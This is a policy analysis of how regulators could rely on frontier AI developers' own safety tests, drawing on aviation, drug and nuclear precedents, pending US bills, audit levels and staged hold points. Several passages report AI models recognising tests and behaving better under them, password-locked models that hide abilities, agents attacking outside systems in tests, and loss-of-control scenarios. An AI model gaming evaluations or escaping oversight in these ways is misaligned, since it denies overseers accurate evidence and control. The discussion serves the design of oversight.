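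The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. This would be close to a hold point, because someone outside the company would judge the evidence. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about classified threats, although an agency could solve part of the problem by hiring private specialists.

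Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would set a much higher bar for blocking a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if a disaster involving a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model was foreseeable in the near future and met SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

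A judge would protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions, a legitimate concern for a company that has already had to suspend a model. But Anthropic's draft would also require the government to show that a model was dangerous, whereas Boeing has to show that its aircraft is safe. AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets in simulations is worrying, but it would not by itself convince many judges that more than 50 people were likely to be killed or badly hurt soon. The government might therefore lose in the uncertain cases where caution matters most.

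Other proposals are less developed or have made little progress:

- In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report, wrote in September that the government could block certain models and that companies could challenge this in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.
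- Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a framework, not an introduced bill. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies would also need a charter to operate, but the framework does not define an AI company.
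- A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).
- An older U.S. Senate bill, S.2938 from 2025, would ban the deployment of advanced AI systems by developers that had not met its requirements, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It would also set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department.

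### Missed deadlines and disputed results

These schemes differ most when the reviewers run out of time or disagree with the developer.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | If officials have not finished reviewing | If officials dispute the developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer may release | The Commission can test the model, ask for changes or seek its withdrawal, with fines for refusal |
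| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer may release | The attorney general can seek a penalty for a misleading statement or a broken framework |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary scheme | The developer may release | The order gives officials no power to stop the release |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | The developer may release after the deadline | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations first |
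| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | No official approval needed | The Commerce Department must persuade a judge to halt the model |
| Senate draft | No published text | Undecided | The government could block the model, and the company could go to court |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework only | A high-risk system needs approval before release | A high-risk system needs approval before release |

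The American AI Security Act and the Charter Act would both require a review before release, but they have opposite rules for what happens if the government does not respond. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model if the government did not finish the review on time. This protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency and gives the NSA a reason to work quickly. The FDA's 30-day limit for objecting to human studies of new devices works similarly. But those studies expose a limited number of patients under close observation, while an AI company could release its model to millions of people at once.

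The NSA's ability to meet its deadline would depend partly on how often developers changed their models. Suppose five developers each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year. The agency would have two or three reviews under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. Each review might need specialists in both hacking and biology. If the agency had enough staff for only two reviews at a time, it would soon have to choose between rushing them and letting some models through unreviewed.

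The review's start date would also matter. OpenAI first warned about Astra's cyber abilities on 7 August 2026 and gave selected organisations access on 3 September. A 30-day review that began with the warning would have delayed that release by only three days, while a 60-day review would have delayed it until 6 October. But if the review could begin before the company had handed over complete records and a working version of the model, a developer could use up much of the review period by being slow. The FAA avoids this because it can withhold an authorization until it has the analysis it needs, as it did with the 777X, though Boeing and its customers then bear the cost of the delay.

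The Charter Act would put the burden of a late review on AI developers, because a high-risk system could not go on sale without approval. This gives the public the most protection from such delays, provided the authority can define "high-risk" and staff its testing facilities. Otherwise a useful and fairly safe model could wait for months because nobody was available to examine it.

### After the November elections

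Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This improves the prospects for a mandatory review, but none of the federal proposals has become law. Like all pending bills, the American AI Security Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the House has only referred it to committees. Thune will also lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz of its Commerce Committee, so their draft may change or stall.

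The majorities are also too small to pass a new law over a president's veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump's June order rejected mandatory licensing, so any power to block models will probably need substantial Republican support or a change of position by the White House.

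The FRONTIER Act shows how difficult that may be. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict.

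Overriding state laws could matter as much as the new audits. The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would both override some state laws, and the June House draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. If Congress passed a weak federal law that overrode state laws, California could lose some of the information it now receives, and Illinois might never get its audits.

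## Can the methods used for aircraft, devices and reactors work for frontier AI?

Bills such as the American AI Security Act would let officials hold back an AI model, much as the FAA held back the 777X's official flights. But to rely on Boeing's tests, the FAA also needed a test aircraft that matched the design, engineers who could follow the analysis, and rules that specified what the analysis had to prove.

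### What reliance has depended on

The successes and failures in aviation, medical devices and nuclear power suggest eight conditions for relying on a company's tests. As of early December 2026, frontier AI does not fully meet any of them. The older sectors don't always meet them either, as the 737 MAX showed.

| Condition | Example from the older evidence | Frontier AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
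| A stable product | Some 737 MAX flight tests used an older version of MCAS | Partly met | A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, but often changes the tools, filters and instructions around it |
| A test plan agreed in advance | The FAA approves the procedure and pass criteria before a test | Unmet | Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and can replace them |
| Tests known to predict the failure | Reactor vendors check accident simulations against several rigs | Unmet | A success can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but nobody has shown that a clean result predicts safe behaviour in use |
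| Power to witness, inspect and repeat | FDA inspectors found invented animal weights by visiting the laboratory | Partly met | The European Commission can demand records and test a model, but US and UK testers mostly need the developer's agreement |
| Staff able to judge | The FAA delegated MCAS before its own engineers understood it | Partly met | Government institutes have capable testers, but AISI ran out of time on GPT-6 Astra |
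| Testers shielded from commercial pressure | False pollution reports in Gujarat fell after a reform that included independent payment and repeat checks | Unmet | Employees run most of the tests, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access |
| Penalties for false statements, and power to withdraw approval | The FDA rejected all data from three laboratories | Partly met | California can penalise misleading statements and the EU can seek a recall, but most governments have given no approval that they could withdraw |
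| Reports of failures in use | Rare harms from a heart valve may appear only after thousands of patients have it | Partly met | California requires reports, but only of a narrow class of incidents |

A legislature could supply several of the missing conditions fairly quickly by requiring developers to agree their test plans with an agency, giving officials access to models and protecting the people who run the tests. Hiring enough staff would take longer. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US licensing scheme, notes that the FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, while only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government.

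Passing a law can't produce tests that predict failures. This is the most serious gap, because the other conditions mainly help a regulator confirm that a test result is genuine, and a genuine result is of little use if it doesn't predict what the model will do after release.

### The case for a gate before the science is ready

*Certified Safe* takes the FAA's type certificate as its main example. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission to begin training. While the model trained, the developer and a new federal agency would agree on safety requirements and a test for each. The developer would run the tests, and the agency would check the results and decide where the developer could deploy the model.

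According to the proposal, AI suits this approach because developers already build models in distinct stages, as aircraft makers do. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so the agency would have few applications to review. Developers would also have to disclose safety information that they now have little reason to share.

The difficult part is writing the requirements. *Certified Safe* calls for them to be specific, testable and complete enough that a model meeting all of them would be ready for use. One FAA rule, for example, requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. This requirement is clearly connected to safety, since an aircraft that can't climb may hit an obstacle. The proposal's example for AI is a sufficiently low rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. Anyone can measure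 that rate, but it is much less closely connected to harm in actual use.

Some later advocates of mandatory audits answer that aviation, medicine and nuclear power were regulated before their safety science was mature. US officials were examining aircraft in 1927, 55 years before the FAA adopted its one-in-a-billion target. They argue that regulators should set a demanding standard now, because companies that can't sell a model without good evidence will pay for the research needed to produce that evidence.

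*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with an official veto. The veto leads a company to test more, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would collect by itself. A drug company also has reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next drug. *Certified Safe* expects this incentive to be strong in AI, where competitors overtake a model within about a year and its developer soon needs approval for a new one. An aircraft maker needs approval for a new design much less often.

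The early history of drug regulation is weaker support for using these methods on frontier AI than it first appears. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse one. But chemists already knew how to detect the poison, and an outside laboratory found it soon after doctors reported the deaths. The government only had to make companies use a kind of test that already existed, whereas nobody yet has a working test for some of the worst AI risks.

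Later developments in drug regulation are a better precedent. The 1962 requirement to prove that drugs were effective helped establish a system of clinical trials, and Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's standards grew alongside pharmacology and statistics. An approval requirement for AI could speed up research on testing in the same way. It would also give developers a reason to train their models to pass the official tests, which might not make the models any safer.

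*Certified Safe* grades 12 difficulties and calls five "deep", meaning that approval could fail unless much more work is done. Two concern the tests: writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets each one. The other three are secret deployment, computing thresholds that go out of date, and delays that could make the United States lose its lead in AI.

The disagreement is largely about what a regulator should do while the tests remain inconclusive. Refusing every model that lacks conclusive evidence would be close to a ban, while approving such models may lead the public to mistake approval for proof of safety. The advocates are right that a regulator can start before the science is mature, but it would have to choose between these errors from the start.

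### Doubts about copying the FDA

Carpenter and Ezell are concerned that the FDA depends on conditions that people rarely notice, starting with a clearly defined product, though they do not argue that approval could never work for AI. A drug is a particular molecule, so the agency can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. A business that buys access to an AI model may train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter the risk. Treating every change as a new product would give the regulator far too many to review, but if no change counts, an approval may soon describe a product that nobody uses.

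Regulators have dealt with a milder version of this problem. The FDA approves some software changes in advance, and California's SB 53 applies again when a developer substantially modifies a model. These rules can work, but a review limited to changes can miss a danger, as happened with the 737 MAX.

Responsibility is also spread over several parties. The company that deploys a model may choose the model's instructions and safeguards but lack the developer's expertise and confidential information. Regulators could require the deployer to show that the developer's results apply to its own product. This works less well when the developer publishes the model's weights, because then anyone can become a deployer.

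Carpenter and Ezell are most concerned about uncertainty. Doctors have long known that drugs can damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it happens. With AI, experts may identify a danger but be unable to estimate its probability, or they may not think of it at all. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests in which people try to make an AI model misbehave are similarly limited by what the testers can imagine.

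However, a regulator may not need a precise probability. *Certified Safe* suggests that once a risk is below a clearly unacceptable level, companies should be required to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. A sound finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability would also avoid part of the problem, but only for dangers that someone has thought to test for.

Harm from AI may also reach people who never used the product and countries that never approved it. A strict US regulator would offer limited protection if a developer elsewhere released a similar model. Countries sometimes tighten their rules rather than compete to have the weakest. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe's drug regulation, once looser, moved towards the American standard. That change took decades, while an AI model can be copied to another country in minutes.

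Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements once a product is on sale. Companies made 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies of new drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. An AI developer might similarly promise careful monitoring and then neglect it. This is a reason for regulators to get the most important evidence before release, when they have the most influence.

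Carpenter and Ezell offer the best general reply to their own objections, which is that regulators learn. From 1906, the federal government could remove dangerous drugs from the market, but it could not block most of them before sale until the 1930s. Officials might likewise learn enough from lighter AI rules, such as reporting requirements, to run an approval scheme later. However, Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst accidents may leave no chance to recover and learn.

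### Rules that expect revision

The science of AI risk is immature, and Karnofsky expects a full understanding to take decades if researchers work in isolation. He proposes that AI companies develop safety practices the way technology companies develop products, by adopting imperfect ones now, using them, and revising them as they find mistakes. Developers' own safety frameworks are an early example. Google DeepMind called the first version of its framework "exploratory".

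This approach avoids the unrealistic demands that AI development stop, or that regulation wait, until risk management matures. Karnofsky suggests that critics pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

Revising safety practices after an incident worked reasonably well when OpenAI expanded its monitoring following the Hugging Face attack. The attack was serious enough to expose a weakness but left the company able to correct it. Revision is much less useful against a catastrophe that isn't preceded by a smaller incident. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company relaxed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule was inconvenient. Early, flexible practices are therefore a good source of ideas for regulation, but regulators have poor grounds for relying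 on them if the company can change them while its own model is under review.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed applying the rules to companies instead, for example those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimated that only five to ten US firms were developing frontier systems.

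Computing thresholds go out of date quickly. A projection cited in *Certified Safe* has the cost of matching a model at the 10^26 threshold falling from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, halving about every seven months. A regulator would have reason to raise a fixed threshold, because cheaper computing brings more small developers over it, but also to lower it, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models while staying below it.

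Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a system's abilities depend on its tools and on how much computing power it uses while running. AISI's tests with higher token caps support this. Some risks have little to do with any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems or leaking a valuable training method. Company-wide rules could cover these risks, as well as accidents that happen before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

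But regulators who oversee the company still need to judge the model, since Boeing's long safety record did not make MCAS safe. A small firm below the spending limit could also make a published model dangerous by modifying it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should still concern models, and their proposal is best understood as a way to decide which companies have duties. It leaves open what evidence those companies should have to produce. SB 53 already combines the two approaches, with thresholds for both computing power and revenue.

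### A product that may recognise the test

Unlike an aircraft, which flies no more safely with an FAA pilot on board, an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. This seems to undermine certification by testing, but the older sectors have had related problems.

Volkswagen sold 11 million vehicles with "defeat devices", which reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. When regulators asked about the discrepancies, the company gave them false or incomplete technical explanations. Regulators learned of the devices in August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them. People can also behave differently in a test, as test pilots do when they know which failure is coming.

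An AI developer could cheat much as Volkswagen did. Researchers have shown that developers can "password-lock" a model by training it to imitate a weaker model unless the user enters a password. A dishonest developer could give a regulator the locked version. Inspections, penalties and protection for whistleblowers would help against this, because someone at the company would know about the password.

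AI poses a new difficulty because a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. If a model picked up the behaviour during training, the developer might be as unaware of it as the regulator. No employee could then report it, and the threat of a fine would not help the company find it.

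Regulators could still compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in one task in 1,000 during tests and one in 100 in real work. In a random sample of 1,000 real tasks, reviewers should find about ten violations rather than the one expected from the tests, which would be good evidence that the tests were misleading. If the real rate were one in a million, they would need to review about ten million tasks to expect ten violations. The comparison can therefore help detect common misbehaviour, but it can't establish that a model would never do something catastrophic.

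The difference between AI and these other technologies affects some tests more than others. It most weakens reassuring results about what a model is inclined to do. But a model that breaks into a fully protected browser has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

### A product that nobody can recall

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on where it runs. If users reach it only through the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. That makes it easier to withdraw than an implanted heart valve or a fleet of aircraft spread across many airlines.

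Published weights are much harder to control. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the poisonous medicine, and they eventually recovered the 234 gallons that remained. A recall like that works because nobody can use a bottle once it has been collected. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and share the result.

A decision to allow publication is therefore close to permanent and should require stronger evidence. Tests of the model's safeguards would provide very little of that evidence. The regulator would need to know what the model could do after someone had removed the safeguards and trained it further, possibly with methods that did not exist at the time of the review.

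Theft causes a different problem, because it can happen before any release decision. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and Carpenter and Ezell see little danger that someone will seize it for another purpose. An AI model that fails its safety tests may be the one a thief wants. Refusing to approve the model keeps it off the market but does not prevent someone from stealing the file.

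This is the best argument in *Certified Safe* for requiring approval before training. The agency could check the developer's security first, although research cited in the paper suggests that even heavy spending may not stop the most capable governments from stealing the model's weights. The agency could not yet test the model's behaviour, since the model would not exist. The developer would predict how the model's abilities would grow, then check those predictions against the results at several points during training. If the model turned out much more capable than expected, the agency could require better security or a pause. Nuclear operators do something similar when they raise a new reactor's power in steps, but they have much better theories to base their predictions on.

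### The nearest match for each risk

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. It favours choosing different tools for different kinds of harm instead of copying one industry. That seems right, because capabilities, safeguards and loss of control need different kinds of evidence.

**Dangerous-capability tests** most resemble toxicity tests on medical devices, because both look for a harmful property. Toxicologists can check that their method works by including a substance they know is harmful. AI testers could do the same with password-locked models, which hide a known ability, and check whether an evaluator finds it. The comparison is imperfect because a model's capabilities, unlike a material's toxicity, may increase when someone provides better tools.

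**Safeguards** have no close match in the three older sectors. Nuclear power comes nearest, because reactors have several layers of protection and their designers have to ask what might defeat them all at once. But most of the safety analysis concerns accidents, not deliberate attacks. Cybersecurity is a better model. Kierans and colleagues emphasise its continuous monitoring, organised reporting of weaknesses and duty to fix them. These practices are based on the assumption that people will keep finding new attacks, so a test before release could only be the beginning. A useful principle from nuclear law is that an operator can be liable for harm caused by outsiders if its own security was inadequate.

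**Loss of control** is closest to a severe reactor accident. Kierans and colleagues call nuclear power the most direct parallel for catastrophic risk and compare a reactor meltdown to an AI system taking control against human wishes. Nobody can safely stage either disaster in full, so the evidence has to come from smaller experiments, such as AISI's tests of Astra on a simulated internet.

Reactor engineers know the basic equations, so they can calculate many of the distortions in a small test rig. This gives them a large advantage in applying the rig's results to a full-size reactor. Nobody has equivalent equations for how an AI model's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable or gains access to more systems. AI developers can copy the nuclear practice of using several imperfect experiments, but they can't yet say how far the results apply beyond the tests.

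Aviation is the better guide to what people will do when a model starts to escape their control. AI developers may overestimate how quickly staff will respond to an alarm, as Boeing did with pilots. OpenAI's slow response to its monitor's alarm in September 2026 suggests that the risk is real. A developer that relies on human intervention should measure how quickly the staff who will be on duty respond to an alarm, without telling them that it is a test.

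## What would make a developer's staged tests fit to rely on?

A developer can run a surprise drill to see how quickly its staff respond to an alarm, but a regulator would have more reason to trust the result if an outsider had watched. Most proposals for making developers' tests more reliable would let outsiders see more, give them more power to object, or both.

### Evaluators inside the company

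An outside tester who gets a finished model for a few days sees only what the developer hands over. An embedded evaluator, who has continuing access inside the company, could also see abandoned test runs, late changes to the model and disagreements among staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving evaluators permanent access, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month.

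On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

- The evaluator controls what it publishes, has no other significant business with the developer, and takes no payment that depends on its findings.
- The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree.
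- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- The developer can't punish unwelcome findings with lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' sensitive data.

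Direct contact with the board would fix a weakness in Boeing's arrangement, where delegates first had to try to resolve their concerns inside their own unit. The main drawback is the security risk, since each evaluator with an employee's access adds an account that a thief could use to reach the model's weights.

Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. If that business is significant, the arrangement breaks the letter's first condition. Accenture's evaluators may still do honest work, but their employer could lose sales by upsetting Anthropic, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors could lose clients. OpenAI's chief executive,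 Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Embedding is too new in AI for anyone to know whether it catches problems that ordinary outside tests miss.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has argued that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them (*Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). The letter's signatories also wanted embedded evaluation to complement other outside scrutiny. Both points are sound, because an evaluator can't do all of a developer's testing, and a developer shouldn't be able to admit one favoured evaluator and turn everyone else away.

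### How deep the audit goes

Outside audits can differ greatly in what the auditors saw. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences clear.

Level 1 is the best current practice. It involves some outside testing with limited access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company, including those from models that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

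Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about something important. Brundage and colleagues concluded that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A regulator that relies on an audit today therefore accepts some risk of deception, however carefully the auditors work.

The levels help mainly by making that risk explicit. A regulator could accept a level 1 audit for a small update but require level 2 for a new model that may help with cyberattacks. Deeper audits cost more because auditors have to interview staff and study training records, computing use and the company's decisions. Their findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues proposed that each finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, if an auditor tested a model without internet access, the finding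 would lapse when the developer gave the model that access.

### Writing down the argument

AISI explains that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice break into a well-defended company. The developer might argue that such an attack requires finding a previously unknown flaw, and that the model failed to find one in 500 attempts. A reviewer can then challenge each step. Perhaps a novice could use a known flaw that the company hadn't fixed, or the model might have found a new one if the 500 attempts had had a higher token cap. A system card may contain the same test results but leave readers to work out what they prove.

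AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument in November 2024, and an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. A developer needs a safeguards case once its model has the dangerous ability, as GPT-6 Astra does in hacking.

A safety case covers only the use it describes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits a safety case's argument to "a given context", so a case for a coding assistant that works under supervision would not cover the same model running continuously by itself.

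OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies the idea earlier than a release review would, before a frontier training run may continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* described some of the practices the company recommended:

- tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress;
- storing records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them;
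- pausing a run automatically and alerting the person on call before a model does harm.

Records that nobody can edit would be especially useful to a regulator, because a developer could not leave out a failed run without being noticed. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by employees or the public. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the first of them will probably be incomplete.

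Reviewing a safety case probably takes more work than writing one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that developers and regulators lacked the capacity to review safety cases properly, and that nobody knew how to show that more dangerous future systems were safe. A developer's safety case will also tend to favour the conclusion the developer wants. A regulator could pay a second team to write the best case against release, so that the regulator's staff don't have to find every weakness themselves.

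### Agreeing on good practice first

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by AISI on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices and controls the institute considered most urgent. AISI argued that rapid progress had outpaced several existing practices and that risks were emerging earlier, while developers were still building their models. It wants to work out good practice with developers rather than impose requirements, and this work could later inform formal standards.

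Voluntary advice could eventually provide an agreed account of what a competent test looks like, which a regulator needs before it can make a finding. It costs little, and developers already cooperate with some of the work. In July 2026, for example, AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses. But a developer can ignore the advice when following it becomes expensive.

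Four days later, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include doing a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and starting the work only when leadership is satisfied. This is a hold point, but the company's own leaders decide whether work can proceed.

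The agencies also defined a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A shared definition would let regulators compare incident counts from different companies. But this definition classes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so a regulator would have to count those separately.

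### Running the same tests twice

OpenAI and AISI disagreed about whether Astra was more likely than its predecessor to attack systems outside its task. They had used different tests, so nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from the tests and how much from the testers' methods. Parallel testing would remove some of this uncertainty. The developer and an outside body would separately run the same tests on the same version of the model, and each would send its results to the regulator before seeing the other's.

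If the results differed, the two teams would compare their records. They might find that one had used a low token cap, scored cheating differently or forgotten to switch off a filter. When the FAA compared Boeing's inspections with its own, in alternate weeks, it could not find such causes because the two sides checked different aircraft.

The test questions would have to stay secret. The US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it keeps from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secrecy is harder to maintain in parallel testing because the developer's staff have to run the tests too. The developer could keep its testers separate from the people who train the model, and the outside body could retire questions after one use. An embedded evaluator could check that no used question appeared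 in later training data. Writing new questions would probably cost more than running the tests a second time.

The nearest precedents are joint tests by the British and American institutes. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. These tests show that two public bodies can test one model together, but a regulator would learn more about a developer's reliability from a blind comparison with the developer's own results.

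Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has suggested that rival developers test each other's models before release. Developers have the necessary experts and computing power, but each would see a competitor's unreleased product and might test it leniently in return for the same treatment. US competition law could also be an obstacle. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions from that law while lobbying for new regulations.

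A regulator could decide which findings to delegate by looking at how often its results have agreed with the developer's. Even if all 20 of 20 comparisons agreed, the developer's results could still be wrong up to 14% of the time, by the formula for tests without a failure. The regulator should therefore start by delegating low-stakes findings and keep repeating a random sample of the developer's tests. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the model had recognised that it was being tested both times and behaved well for that reason.

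### One release through four hold points

This hypothetical example assumes that a country has given a regulator the power to block a model and an embedded evaluator already works at the developer. To identify each version, the developer calculates a "fingerprint", a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it came from.

| Hold point | Evidence due | Who witnesses or repeats it | How the version is fixed | What stops progress | Who may overrule a stop |
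|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Alignment tests, every training incident and an emergency drill | The embedded evaluator runs the drill and repeats some tests | A fingerprint of the weights goes to the regulator | Too much misbehaviour, a failed drill or an unexplained incident | The company's board, with written reasons to the regulator |
| Before outside testers | The developer's sealed results and a security check of the test environment | The outside body tries to escape from the environment | Separate fingerprints for versions with and without safeguards | A route to real systems, or a fingerprint that doesn't match | Nobody, until the developer fixes the fault |
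| Before limited access | A safety case, parallel test results and attacks on the safeguards | The outside body repeats the protected tests, and the regulator reviews the case | The fingerprint also covers instructions, tools and filters | Unfinished tests, an unexplained disagreement or inadequate safeguards | The head of the regulator, with published reasons |
| Before general release | Incidents and a sample of tasks from limited access | The regulator draws and reads its own sample | The same fingerprint, with every change explained | More misbehaviour than the tests predicted, or an unresolved serious incident | A court, if the developer appeals |

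**Before internal use**, the developer reruns 10,000 of its employees' past tasks with the new model, which seriously violates its instructions in two of them. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such violations is about 6.3 in 10,000, below the agreed maximum of 10, so the model passes this test. The evaluator then sets off an alarm at night without warning. Staff take 50 minutes to stop the model, but the plan allows only 10, so internal use waits until the developer has improved its alert system and passed another drill.

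Before the outside testers begin, the regulator finds that the model's fingerprint has changed because the training team kept improving the model for a week. The developer has to either hand over the older version or repeat its tests on the new one, and it chooses to repeat them. The outside testers then discover that the test environment can reach the internet through a service for downloading software. They delay the tests for two days while the developer closes the gap, which is much better than discovering the connection after the model has attacked a real company.

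**Before limited access**, the developer and the outside body each run 400 protected hacking tasks. The developer reports that the model solved 120, and the outside body reports 170. If the two set-ups were equally good and each attempt was independent, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. With 12 and 17 successes out of 40, it would occur nearly three times in ten, so small parallel tests can raise false alarms. According to the records, the developer used a lower token cap. At 170, the model exceeds the agreed threshold for dangerous hacking, so the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. The developer has to strengthen the safeguards and let the outside body attack them.

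**Before general release**, the regulator reads 5,000 randomly chosen tasks from customers who agreed to take part. The first tests implied that about one of these tasks would contain a serious violation, or about three at the tests' upper limit. The regulator finds nine, eight of which involve a new tool that lets the model make payments. It allows general release without the tool, and the developer can apply to add it later with new evidence.

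The developer's board makes the final decision only at the first hold point, while the model is still under the developer's control. Even that may give the company too much freedom, since a model in internal use can reach the internet if its containment fails. A stricter scheme would let the regulator block internal use of any model that might have a dangerous capability.

### Delay, secrets and a shortage of people

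Each hold point takes time. The stricter security rules OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack imposed significant costs and delays on its research, and many training and testing jobs were still on hold in mid-August (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow releases, but said they gave it greater confidence to proceed.

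Some of the delay is avoidable. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. If they started during training, more of their work could overlap with the developer's. But changing the test schedule would not resolve the objection that a careful developer could fall behind a rival in a country without the same rules.

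Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors could read the most sensitive material on site, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement, without sharing it with the rest of their team.

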